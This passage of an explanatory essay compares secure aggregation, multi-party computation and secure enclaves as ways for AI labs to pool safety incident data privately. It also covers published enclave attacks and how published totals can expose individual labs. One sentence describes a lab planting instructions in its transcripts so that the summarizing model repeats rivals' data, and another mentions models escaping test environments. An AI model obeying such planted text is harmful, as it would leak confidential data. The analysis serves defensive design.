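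A single message reveals nothing about the sender's count. An outsider who sees A's message, 29, doesn't know that A's three masks add up to 26 modulo 100. If the masks added up to 29, A had no incidents, and if they added up to 79, A had 50. Each of the hundred possible mask totals is equally likely and corresponds to a different count, so A was just as likely to send 29 whatever its count was.

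B and C could try to work out A's count by combining what they know. They hold two of A's masks, 41 and 17, and subtracting these from A's message leaves 71. This is A's count plus the mask that A shares with D, and since that mask could be any number, they can't work out A's count from it. B and C do learn from the published total that A and D had five incidents between them. If D joined them, the three could remove every mask and find A's count, but they could also find it by subtracting their own counts from the total. A group of colluders never learns more from the messages than from the total.

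Abbe and colleagues prove that the protocol reveals only the total, for any number of participants, provided they follow the rules and don't collude. They also ran a three-party example many times with the same secrets and plotted the messages, which were spread evenly over every combination with the right sum.

The labs need new masks every time, because if A reused its masks a month later and sent 31, everyone could see that it had two more incidents. The order of sending matters too. Once A, B and C have posted their messages, D can remove its own masks from them, learn that the other three had 10 incidents in total, and then claim a technical problem and send nothing. The labs can prevent this by sending their messages to a server that releases only the total, provided that the server doesn't share what it has received with D.

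### When a lab drops out

Real technical trouble might also keep D's message from arriving. The messages from A, B and C would then add up to 101, or 1 modulo 100, although the three labs had 10 incidents. Their messages would still contain the masks they share with D, which add up to 191 and which only D's message can cancel.

The remaining labs could reveal those three masks so that the server can subtract 191. But another lab might drop out before it answers, leaving more masks to remove, and so on. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem because its participants are phones, which often lose their connection. In its protocol, developed mainly at Google, a server passes messages between the participants and adds up the results.

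In their version, each pair of labs generates the same masks without sending them to anybody. Each lab publishes one key and keeps another private. A combines its private key with B's public key, B combines its private key with A's public key, and both get the same secret number. They use that number as a seed from which a program generates as many masks as they need. Anyone with D's private key could therefore recreate all of D's masks.

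Before it sends any results, each lab splits its private key into shares, using the cryptographer Adi Shamir's method. Suppose a lab wants to share the number 20 so that any two shares are enough to recover it. The lab draws a line that starts at 20 and has a random slope, say 13. The line's height is 33 after one step, 46 after two and 59 after three, and the lab gives one of these heights to each of three other labs. Any two of them can draw the line and find that it starts at 20. One alone can't, because a line through a single point could have started anywhere. The real calculation is modulo a prime number, so that the size of a share reveals nothing either. To require three, four or any other threshold *t* of shares, the lab uses a curve with more bends.

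If D drops out, any *t* of the labs can send the server their shares of D's key. The server then rebuilds the key, recreates the masks and subtracts them. This works even if a few more labs drop out in the meantime, as long as *t* remain.

If D was only slow, its message, 11, may arrive just after the server has rebuilt D's key. The server can then remove D's masks and read its count of 2. A dishonest server could do the same by pretending that D had dropped out. Bonawitz et al. therefore have every lab add a private mask that no other lab knows. If D's private mask is 57, D sends 68 instead of 11, and a server that has rebuilt D's key can recover only 59, which is 2 plus the unknown 57. D also splits the seed of its private mask into shares and gives them to the other labs. For each lab, the others release shares of its key if it dropped out, or shares of its private mask's seed if it stayed.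 An honest lab never releases both for the same lab.

If everyone follows the protocol but some parties share what they see, the server and up to *t* − 1 labs can learn only the sum of the remaining labs' numbers. A server that cheats is more dangerous, because it could collect both kinds of share by telling some labs that D is present and others that D has gone. To prevent this, each lab signs the list of participants it received and continues only if at least *t* labs have signed the same list. A cheating server would need 2*t* signatures for its two lists. Honest labs sign only one list, but labs colluding with the server can sign both, so with *n* labs, *c* of them dishonest, the server can get at most *n* + *c* signatures. The protocol is safe when 2*t* is greater than *n* + *c*.

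With six labs and a threshold of five, a cheating server would need help from four labs, and the protocol still works if one lab drops out. Lowering the threshold to four allows two labs to drop out, but the server would then need help from only two labs.

All this depends on the labs having each other's genuine keys. Otherwise the server could impersonate five of the labs, collect every share of the sixth lab's key and read its number. Phones need a trusted directory of keys to prevent that, but staff from six companies could exchange keys in person. The companies also might not need the repair procedure. If D fails to send, the others can discard their masks and start again, since a delay until the next morning would be acceptable.

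### Splitting each number among servers

Labs can avoid the dropout problem altogether by splitting their counts instead of masking them. In the system that Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh (2017), in *Prio*, designed, each participant breaks its number into random pieces that add up to it, and sends one piece to each of several servers. Each server adds up the pieces it receives and publishes the result. With two servers and the same four labs, it might look like this:

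| Lab | Secret count | Piece for server 1 | Piece for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 88 | 15 |
| B | 0 | 36 | 64 |
| C | 7 | 61 | 46 |
| D | 2 | 9 | 93 |
| Sum modulo 100 | 12 | 94 | 18 |

The published sums, 94 and 18, add up to 112, which is again 12 modulo 100. The only number Server 1 receives from C is 61, which C picked at random. If D never sends anything, the servers add up the other three labs' pieces without any repair, because no other lab's message depends on D.

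One honest server is enough to protect every lab, even if all the other servers collude with any number of rival labs. The labs can strengthen this guarantee by choosing operators who are unlikely to conspire, such as a British government institute, an American university and an industry body. A lab that still trusts none of them could run one of the servers itself.

Prio protects the secrets better than it protects the total. The total is correct only if all the servers are honest, since any of them could add five to its sum undetected. Prio also needs every server to report. *SEPIA* (Burkhart, Strasser and colleagues, 2009), a system for pooling data about attacks and outages across networks, uses Shamir's method instead, so that a bare majority of the servers can recover the result. But a majority can also recover the secrets, so the system is safe only while fewer than half of the servers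 collude.

Prio can also check the form of a number that no server can read. Without this check, a lab could enter 40 in a count of yes/no findings and ruin the total. A valid entry *x* is 0 or 1, so the lab must prove that *x*(*x* − 1) = 0 without revealing *x*. It encodes the inputs to each multiplication in two polynomials, *f* and *g*, and the outputs in a third, *h*, which should equal *f* times *g*. It sends shares of these to the servers, which together test the equation at one random point. If the lab has faked an output, *h* can equal *f* times *g* at only a few points. With *M* multiplications in the check, a false proof passes with a probability of at most (2*M* + 1)/*p*, where *p* is the modulus, and this is negligible for a modulus of around 2¹²⁸. The protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues has no check of this kind. Prio checks only the form of a number, so a false count of the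 right form still passes.

### One message and a committee

Google has used two generations of secure aggregation on phones, but both required the phones to stay online for several rounds of messages, which limited their use. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, May 2026) presents a replacement in which each phone sends a single encrypted message and can then disconnect.

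The method uses encryption in which the keys add up along with the messages. In a simplified version, the four labs hide their counts by adding random keys of 40, 75, 22 and 58, and send 43, 75, 29 and 60. The server adds these and gets 207, or 7 modulo 100. A committee that holds shares of the keys tells the server only their sum, 195, or 95 modulo 100. Subtracting 95 from 7 modulo 100 gives the total count, 12. Google's real system uses far more elaborate encryption and draws its committees from the phones themselves. It also adds noise to the result for differential privacy, and it runs inside a secure enclave, so an attacker who breaks the hardware still has to break the cryptography.

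Here the server must not collude with enough committee members to reconstruct a decryption key. Gascón and Raykova do not say how many that is. They wrote that Android's SafetyCore, a service that helps protect users from unwanted content, "will leverage" the system, so in May this deployment was still planned.

Other one-message designs differ in what their helpers must do. In *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024), each participant also sends only one message. Willow, developed in 2024 by cryptographers from Google and elsewhere, lets participants come and go, but it needs one committee to decrypt and another to check that the server added correctly. According to *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026), the checking requires no private information, so members who only check have nothing to leak.

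Six labs would probably gain little from any of these committee designs, which save work when there are millions of participants. A committee of outside organizations that hold pieces of keys is similar to a set of Prio servers, and under Prio a lab also sends everything at once and is finished.

### What the labs could compute

Many useful statistics turn out to be sums in disguise. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh give a long list, and several of them suit labs' results:

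- **Sums and means.** An overall incident rate takes two sums and a division, and so does an average test score weighted by the number of questions.
- **Counts above a threshold.** Each lab compares its number with the threshold at home and enters a 1 or a 0. If the question is how many labs had more than two incidents, A and C enter 1, B and D enter 0, and the answer is two.
- **Histograms.** Each lab enters a row of numbers, such as its incidents in each of five severity classes, and the protocol adds up each column.
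- **Spread.** Each lab enters its count and the square of its count. For the four labs these add up to 12 and 62, so the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 2.5. C, with 7 incidents, learns that it is well above the others but not absurdly so. (B, which had none, can narrow the other three labs' counts to two possible sets.)
- **Whether anyone has crossed a line.** A lab that has crossed a danger threshold enters a long random string of bits, and the others enter zeros. The combined string is all zeros only if nobody has crossed, apart from a negligible chance of error. The labs learn that at least one has, but not how many.

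The last method can also find a maximum if there are few possible values. The labs check each value in turn to see whether anyone has reached it, and the maximum is the highest value with a "yes".

A maximum over a large range is harder, and so is a median. A histogram of six labs' exact scores would reveal the median, but also all six scores without names. To reveal only the median, the servers have to compare secret numbers, which requires general multi-party computation.

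Comparing two secret numbers takes much more work than adding them. Servers that hold shares of two secrets can add them without communicating, since each adds its own shares. To multiply two secrets, every server has to send a message to every other server. Burkhart and his co-authors sped up comparisons considerably, but comparing two 32-bit numbers still takes about 800 multiplications in their system.

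This hardly matters for six labs, because a median needs at most 15 comparisons, one for each pair of labs, and the servers can make them all at once. Burkhart and colleagues' method would take fewer than 80 rounds of messages, so it would finish in about half a minute even if each round were delayed by a third of a second.

Matching is one of the harder computations. Labs might want to find items that appear on several of their secret lists, such as jailbreaks or the contractors behind their incidents, without revealing the rest of the lists to each other. Cryptographers call this private set intersection. If the labs can agree beforehand on a list of every contractor they might have used, they only need a histogram with one column per contractor. Otherwise, the servers have to compare every item on one list with every item on the others.

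The network-monitoring system does this for security alerts. Each participant enters a list of weighted items, and the servers reveal an item only if enough participants reported it and its combined weight is high enough. Suppose two labs list the same contractor, one with 5 incidents and the other with 6. With a threshold of two labs, the system would reveal the contractor's name, the total of 11 incidents and which labs reported them. It would keep hidden any contractor that only one lab listed.

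The matching could easily fail, though, because items must be identical. If one lab entered Irregular and another entered the firm's old name, Pattern Labs, the servers wouldn't match them. Nor would they match two jailbreaks that differ by a comma. A lab could also try to learn what others had entered by listing every contractor it could think of and seeing which ones the system returned. The system limits the length of each list, and it can reject duplicates so that a lab can't reach the threshold by entering the same item several times. But with a threshold of two, a lab could still test a limited number of guesses.

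### Adding is cheap and running a model is not

Published tests used far more data than six labs would have. When Bonawitz and colleagues ran their protocol between distant data centers with 500 participants and 100,000 numbers from each, it took about 15 seconds and each participant exchanged less than a megabyte. But when 30% of participants dropped out in a simulation of the same size, the server needed over two minutes of computing to remove their masks.

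Prio comes closer to what labs would need. A participant answering 434 yes/no questions took 26 milliseconds to prepare its answers and proofs, and the servers took under 2 milliseconds to process them. With five servers around the world, Prio was 5.7 times slower than a system with no privacy protection. A system that used a conventional type of proof was 267 times slower. The network-monitoring system added up 21 figures from 25 participants in under 1.6 seconds, on Pentium 4 workstations that were old even in 2009. Even its matching protocol took less than three and a half minutes with 25 participants and 30 items each.

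Six labs with 300 numbers each would need 15 seeds, one for each pair of labs, and each lab would send a few kilobytes. An ordinary laptop could do all of that almost instantly. The labs would spend their money on agreeing what to count and on having their own engineers inspect the software before trusting it.

A language model could in principle read all six labs' transcripts inside the protocol and report any common cause, since multi-party computation can evaluate any function that a computer can, but this would take too many multiplications to be practical. A model with a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, does roughly a billion multiplications for each word it processes. If the model's parameters are secret too, each of these multiplies two secret numbers. The system of Burkhart and colleagues managed about 83,000 such multiplications a second with five servers,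 so it would need more than three hours for each word.

Computers and protocols have improved greatly since then, so that figure is only a rough guide to the scale of the problem. A published model would also need less communication than a secret one, because multiplying a secret by a public number requires no messages. But every layer would still require multiplying and comparing secrets, and Anthropic's wider search alone covered hundreds of millions of transcripts. According to Bluemke and colleagues, multi-party computation generally needs less computing than homomorphic encryption, which lets one machine calculate on data that stays encrypted, but it sends many more messages.

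### What a sum can't carry

Google has faced the same limit with its phones. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* explains that counting alone can't show what people use a voice recorder for, because something has to read and classify each transcript first. Google does that classification in secure enclaves.

Labs could agree on a set of categories, and perhaps on a model to apply them. Each lab would then sort its own transcripts and enter only the number in each category. This is probably the best use of secure aggregation for incidents, and it requires almost nothing extra. But it finds only the kinds of incident that the labs thought of in advance. Before July 2026, they might well have had a category for models that escape from a test environment, but they were much less likely to have one for contractors who leave internet access open.

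Transcripts, fixes and explanations of why incidents happened can't be added up. A lab that has worked out how to block a jailbreak needs other labs to read its description, so a protocol could hide nothing except perhaps the sender's name. If the total is surprisingly high, the labs can't ask follow-up questions without talking to each other outside the protocol, whereas a hub's staff could ask them.

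No pool of AI labs' safety results appears to have used secure aggregation by December 2026, although the basic method is old and the software is free. The privacy trials that labs have joined were about testing a single model, and they relied on hardware. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* describes Anthropic's trial with the UK institute, which used a secure enclave. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a test that also used a secure enclave, in which one of Google DeepMind's proprietary models was tested on secret questions.

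## The case for sealed hardware as the intermediary

A secure enclave could search six labs' transcripts for a common cause without any person reading them, which neither a trusted hub nor secure aggregation can do. An enclave can run almost any program, including a language model. The labs can study the program and decide whether to reject it before they send anything.

The protection need not slow a model much. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same language models with and without it on a server with eight NVIDIA chips. It slowed them by about 1–3% with well-configured software and by 30–40% with unadjusted standard software. One of the models had 229 billion parameters, while the multi-party computation system of Burkhart and colleagues would need hours per word for a model less than a two-hundredth of that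 size. Asad and Grunseid work for a company that specializes in this kind of protection, and they measured only its effect on speed, not its security.

An enclave also leaves less to steal than a hub, because it can delete the labs' data as soon as it has produced an answer, while a hub may keep its archive for years. An intruder would then have to compromise the machine before or during the run.

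### From launch to shutdown

Suppose the six labs want to know which contractors built test environments involved in incidents at more than one lab. They agree on a program in which a language model reads each lab's incident transcripts and notes who built the test environment. The program then prints only the names of contractors linked to incidents at two or more labs, with the total number of incidents for each.

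One of the labs rents a suitable machine from a cloud provider and launches the enclave. According to *Double Blind Evals*, the only privilege this gives that lab over the others is the power to switch the enclave off. The chip creates a new key for the session and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The operating system has no keyboard, screen or remote login, because an administrator who could log in could also change the program after the labs had approved it.

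When the machine starts up, its software loads in layers, from the firmware to the labs' own program. Each layer computes a hash of the next one before handing over control. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different hash.

The chip then puts the hashes into a signed report, called the attestation. The signing key comes from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the signature. The cloud provider doesn't know the key, so it shouldn't be able to forge a report. The report includes a random number chosen by the lab that requested it, which shows that the report is new. It also includes a public key that the enclave has just generated.

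Each lab checks the report itself, so it doesn't have to rely on another lab's check. It verifies the signature and the random number, and compares every hash with that of the software it approved. If any check fails, the lab sends nothing.

If everything matches, the lab encrypts its transcripts with the enclave's public key, so that only the enclave can read them, and uploads them. Once all six labs have done this and given final approval, the enclave runs the program and sends the result to the parties the labs have chosen. It then shuts down and destroys the memory key.

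Cryptographers often explain multi-party computation with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes. *Double Blind Evals* points out that an enclave can solve this problem with a short program that compares the two numbers and then deletes them. The labs' program would be longer, but the procedure would be the same.

### Why the labs should rebuild the software

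A hash identifies a file without showing what the file does. The labs' engineers would read the program's source code, but the enclave runs machine code built from it. If one lab built the machine code, it could add a line that sent it everyone's transcripts. The other labs would see only a hash and couldn't tell that it was the wrong one.

Reproducible builds solve this problem. Ordinary builds of the same source code often produce different files, because they include details such as the time of day. A reproducible build always produces exactly the same file, so each lab can build the program from the source code it has read and compare the file's hash with the one in the attestation. A lab that doesn't want to do this can rely on others, since one honest person who rebuilds the program and publishes a different hash is enough to expose a substitution.

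The labs can't rebuild the lowest layers, because AMD and Intel keep the source code of their chips' internal firmware secret. For these layers they have to trust the manufacturer, as they already do when they accept its certificates. *Double Blind Evals* argues that this layer would be a poor way to attack a particular victim, because every customer gets the same firmware. A lab can also refuse to use a machine with outdated firmware, since the attestation includes the firmware version.

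### Three trials with one lab's model

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial by OpenMined, the UK institute and Anthropic. The trial used GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of a confidential model and dataset. Each side first supplied a fake version of its model or data, so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the real one. Both sides then reviewed and approved the code, and an enclave on Microsoft's cloud ran it.

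With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* gives a looser figure of under two hours. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of the 28 minutes, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. Neither side could hide everything it might have wanted to, because Anthropic saw the institute's test code and the researcher could see how the model was built. Participants also found the security details hard to follow and asked for something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser.

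The next trial involved only one organization. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that would let a regulator or customer verify a model's test scores without seeing the model or the questions. In an enclave on Amazon's cloud, they gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small, openly released Meta model, 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarizing and toxic replies. In their design, the enclave publishes the score with an attestation that ties it to the exact model, test code and questions.

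The prototype was very slow because Amazon's enclaves couldn't use a graphics chip, the kind of processor that normally runs language models. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model and run it on an ordinary processor, where it produced fewer than 2 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. The uncompressed model produced 202 per second on a graphics chip. The compressed model also got 51.4% of the general knowledge questions right, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. The paper's introduction says the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as a graphics chip, but its price table implies about 48 times, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics chip.

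The enclave caused very little of the slowness. The same number of processor cores produced 1.84 tokens per second with the enclave and 2.04 without it, though the machine without it cost half as much to rent. Newer enclaves include graphics chips, so Asad and Grunseid's figures are a better guide to what labs would face now. Schnabl and colleagues say that zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to show that a computation is correct, are orders of magnitude slower than even the prototype.

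In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first trial in which both sides had confidential material to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the method to keeping an exam paper from a student until the exam begins. The model tested was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is small enough to run on one graphics chip.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested the model first. It used prompts that MLCommons, an industry group that maintains AI benchmarks, had withheld from all models. They covered dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model with its own secret prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*,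 the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses. AVERI's staff graded the responses to their prompts themselves.

*Double Blind Evals* acknowledges three gaps in this arrangement. One is that some of Google's code went uninspected, which AVERI accepted. Google wanted to keep parts of its code secret, and the method allows this if the enclave can guarantee that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. To meet this condition, Google would have had to rewrite Gemini's software to use only open-source components, which was too much work for the pilot.

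Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, because the process requires private signing keys. The operating system's source code is public and an external party had validated the build process, which makes this gap less serious. The third gap is more troublesome, because the trial ran on Google's cloud and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. An evaluator worried that Google would read its questions would have had to rely on Google's evidence that it couldn't.

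The paper reports no test scores, and its claim that the enclave adds less than 5% computing overhead comes from an NVIDIA blog post, not from the trial. The trial is still much better evidence than the one in 2024, because a company put a proprietary model into the enclave and two outside organizations supplied questions that would have lost their value if leaked.

### If several labs uploaded finished results

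None of these trials combined results from different labs, so we can only infer how well they apply to pooling. Pooling should be easier in some ways. The labs wouldn't need to bring their own models, so the enclave wouldn't have to run any lab's secret code. The labs could publish the pooling program's full source code and rebuild it themselves. If the program needed a language model to read transcripts, they could use an openly available one and include its hash in what they approve.

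Getting approval would be harder. *Double Blind Evals* identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck even with two parties. With six labs, any one could hold up the rest, and each would have its own security team and lawyers examine a program that would read its worst incidents. The first approval would probably take months, and later ones much less time if the program stayed the same.

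The output would also be riskier than in the trials, where the evaluators received answers to their own questions, because a pool would send its findings to rivals. A language model that summarizes transcripts might quote from them. One lab could plant text in its own transcripts telling the model to repeat the contents of the other labs' transcripts. The labs could prevent such leaks by having the program print only contractors' names from an agreed list, with a count beside each. But then the enclave could report only causes that the labs had thought of in advance, and secure aggregation can already count those. The best reason to use an enclave is to find unexpected causes, which are hard to report without some free text.

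Perhaps the labs could let one trusted person read the free text before its release. That person would also be an intermediary, but would read only a page or two instead of thousands of transcripts.

Follow-up questions would take longer to answer than with a hub. If the program found that two labs shared a contractor and they wanted to know what the contractor had done wrong, they would have to approve a new program and upload their transcripts again. They could call each other instead, but then they would be sharing the details outside the enclave.

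The labs would also have to choose a host. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, sell cloud computing. A lab might reasonably object to uploading its incident transcripts to a rival's data center, even with strong encryption.

### Who the labs still have to trust

The security expert Bruce Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that an enclave lets one company run a chip, another secure it, and the customer control the data. A pool of evaluation results would depend on both companies in different ways, and also on whoever wrote the software.

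The chip maker could do the most damage. It certifies the keys that sign attestations, so it could vouch for a fake enclave. It has strong commercial reasons not to, since no one would buy its protection again if it were caught, but a lab can't check whether it has done so.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's enclave technology, explains that the design guards against the company that operates the machine's software but relies on the company that physically hosts the machine not to tamper with it. The cloud provider usually fills both roles. Researchers have shown that someone with physical access can defeat an enclave without the chip maker's help, so *Double Blind Evals* is too optimistic when it claims that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude.

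The software could also have bugs. Attestation proves which code the enclave loaded, not that the code is correct. If the approved program had a bug that printed part of a transcript whenever a file was damaged, every hash would match and that part would still leak. The labs' engineers would presumably read the pooling program closely, but few of them would read the operating system it runs on.

### Attacks on enclaves

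In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. It extracts secret keys from enclaves on Intel and AMD processors, including some keys that sign attestations. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker can also use stolen attestation keys to run AI programs without NVIDIA's protections. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers took some of these keys from fully updated machines in good standing.

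The attack requires physical access to the server, and both manufacturers cited this as a reason not to treat it as a flaw they had to fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says such attacks remain out of scope, as Intel had said of WireTap and Battering RAM earlier that year. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company doesn't plan any mitigations.

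A later attack broke the same protections in another way. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that an attacker could read an enclave's memory on Intel's TDX, the technology Google had used in the Gemini pilot, and forge an attestation so that a machine running the attacker's software passed as a trusted one. The attack required one brief visit to the server and control of its ordinary software. Its effect on AMD's technology was more limited. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both manufacturers acknowledged the findings and again placed them outside their threat models, and that the researchers saw no simple software fix.

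Manufacturers are entitled to exclude physical attacks from what their products cover, but customers buy enclaves largely to protect data from the cloud provider, whose technicians have physical access to the server. Manufacturers also sometimes fix flaws they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another flaw that requires physical access and falls outside the company's threat model, yet AMD released updates for it. The 2025 attacks may take longer to address, since *TEE Anchor* (2026) says the remedy is to change the processor's memory encryption hardware.

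Some attacks don't require physical access to the machine. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a software-only attack that let a malicious cloud provider read and alter enclave memory on AMD processors and forge attestations. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that AMD acknowledged the problem and listed firmware updates, and Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* say that Google has already protected its customers. Two months earlier, Google and Intel had published a joint security review of TDX, and SecurityWeek reported that one flaw they found would have let an untrusted operator defeat TDX completely.

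Software flaws like these are worse while they last, because an attacker can exploit them remotely, but manufacturers can usually fix them, and a lab can then insist on the fixed version. AMD does exclude one kind of software attack from its promises, which uses side channels, or indirect clues to what a program is doing, such as how long it takes. In *SNPeek*, AMD says the side channels that researchers demonstrated were already known and out of scope.

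For a pool, a forged attestation is more serious than a leak from one badly guarded server, because the six labs could find that every hash matches and still send their transcripts to a machine with no protection. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in closely guarded data centers are harder to attack physically, but this helps only if the labs know that their machine is in one. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that an attestation does not show where the machine is. It proposes that labs and other users match the attestation with a signed statement from the cloud provider showing that the machine belongs to the provider.

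Even the connection to a genuine enclave may be unsafe. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who found that an attacker could divert a user's data to a compromised machine after the user had checked a legitimate one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected real products, including Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

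Unlike a cloud provider's millions of customers, six labs could buy one server, inspect it together and keep it in a locked room that no lab's staff can enter alone. They could also load their transcripts in person to avoid the problem of diverted connections. This would be inconvenient, but they might need the machine for only a few hours each quarter. They would still have to trust the chip maker, and they would need someone to guard the room, though the guard wouldn't have to understand AI safety or read anyone's results.

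If the labs want only a total, they can run secure aggregation inside the enclave, as Google's new system for phones does, so that someone who broke into the enclave would learn only the total. Transcripts can't have this second layer of protection, because the program inside the enclave has to read them.

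## Whether a total over a few labs hides each one

A hub, a protocol and an enclave protect the labs' inputs, but none automatically limits what people can work out from a published total. This hardly matters for a count over millions of phones. But only a handful of labs build the most advanced models, and each lab in a pool of six already knows one of the six numbers.

*Secure Aggregation with an Oblivious Server* (2023) points out that a total can reveal every input if the inputs are predictable enough. As an artificial example, suppose everyone knows that lab A had either 0 or 1 incidents, B either 0 or 10, and C either 0 or 100. A total of 101 then shows that A had 1, B had none and C had 100. Abbe and colleagues claimed that nobody could reverse-engineer their industry-wide totals to learn about an individual bank, but their proof covers only the protocol's messages, not what the total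 reveals.

### Twelve incidents among four labs

Labs A, B, C and D had 3, 0, 7 and 2 incidents, and the protocol gave them a total of 12. An outsider who sees only the total learns little, because four labs can have 12 incidents between them in 455 ways. C can subtract its own 7 and learn that the other three had 5 in total, which they can have in only 21 ways. C also knows that it had more incidents than any other lab.

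Three colluding labs can always find the fourth's count by subtracting their own from the total, but an outsider who knows those three counts can do the same. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) collects the methods that European statistical offices use to stop published tables from exposing individual people and companies. Its chapter *Magnitude tabular data* gives the example of four mining companies in one region and a financial adviser who works for three of them. The adviser can subtract those three companies' figures from the region's total to get the fourth's. AI labs share evaluators and contractors in much the same way. A lab that publishes its own count also makes the others easier to work out, and a court that obtained some of the counts could do the same subtraction.

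A total of zero would show that each lab had no incidents, though few labs would mind that.

Publishing a second total is more dangerous. Suppose D withdraws after a dispute about definitions and the other three publish a corrected total of 10 for the same period. Anyone can then subtract to find that D had 2. Overlapping categories cause the same problem. The handbook's chapter *Frequency tables* has an invented example with two tables of working hours, one with a band for under 20 hours and the other for under 25. Subtracting the first band's count from the second's isolates a single man who worked between 20 and 24 hours. If labs published the number of incidents that lasted over an hour, and later the number over two hours, the difference might be one lab's only incident.

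Publishing another statistic, even one that looks harmless, can reveal the individual counts. If the four labs also publish the sum of their squared counts, 62, to show the spread, only two sets of counts fit both this figure and the total. One is 0, 2, 3 and 7, and the other is 0, 1, 5 and 6. B can't tell which is right because its count, 0, is in both. A, C and D each find their own count only in the first set, so they learn all four counts. They don't learn which lab each of the other counts belongs to, but rivals who follow each other closely could probably guess.

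### Six labs answering yes or no

If six labs count how many of them have crossed a danger threshold, a count of zero or six reveals every lab's answer to everyone. If the count is one, the lab that answered "yes" learns that all its rivals answered "no", so it knows it's ahead. If the count is five, the lab that answered "no" learns that it's behind all the others.

If the count is two, each lab that has crossed the threshold knows that exactly one of its five rivals has too. Without other information, each rival has a 20% chance of being the one. But labs usually know more about each other than that. If two labs have already announced that they crossed, a count of two shows that the other four haven't.

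These revealing counts would be common, because labs would mostly ask about thresholds that few models have crossed. If each of the six labs independently had a one-in-five chance of having crossed a threshold, the count would be zero, one, five or six about 66% of the time. In each of those cases, at least one lab would learn every other lab's answer.

### Hiding a whole lab with noise

In an exact total, only the other labs' numbers hide each lab's number. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) studies this protection in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. It discusses situations where aggregation alone clearly fails to provide differential privacy, which requires noise.

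Under differential privacy, if two sets of inputs differ in only one lab's entry, the chance of getting any given result from one set is at most *e*^ε times the chance of getting it from the other. The labs choose ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more privacy. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. A rival who thought there was a 50% chance that D had crossed the threshold could then raise that estimate to at most 73% after seeing the published count, even if it knew the other labs' answers.

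The usual way to achieve this is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its scale is the most that one lab can change the result, divided by ε, and its standard deviation is √2 times the scale.

One lab can change a yes/no count by 1, so with ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If two of the six labs have crossed, the published count rounds to two only 39% of the time. The rounded count is off by two or more 22% of the time, so a lab that sees a published count of two can't be confident that any lab has crossed.

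The result is worse for an average of test scores. If scores range from 0 to 100, one lab can change the average of six scores by up to 100/6, or 16.7 points. The noise therefore has a standard deviation of about 24 points, and the published average is off by more than 10 points over half the time. A lab that scored 80 could learn almost nothing about how it compares with the others.

| Published figure, with ε = 1 | Most that one lab can change it | Standard deviation of the noise |
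|---|---|---|
| Yes/no count | 1 | 1.4 |
| Average of six scores between 0 and 100 | 16.7 | 24 |
| Average of six scores between 70 and 90 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Total incidents, at most 10 per lab | 10 | 14 |

Agreeing on a narrower range of scores helps, as the third row shows, but a lab with a score outside the range would have to enter the nearest permitted one. A lab whose model scored 40 would enter 70, so the average would hide the result the other labs most needed to know. Each lab's incident count needs a limit too, because otherwise one lab could change the total by any amount. Even with a limit of 10 incidents per lab, the noise would typically be as large as the four labs' total of 12.

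Repeating the question weakens the protection, because the epsilons add up. Four quarterly counts with ε = 1 each have a combined ε of 4, and *e*⁴ is about 55. To keep the combined ε at 1 for the year, the labs would need to add noise with a standard deviation of 5.7 to each count, even though the true count can only be between zero and six.

### Hiding a single incident is cheap

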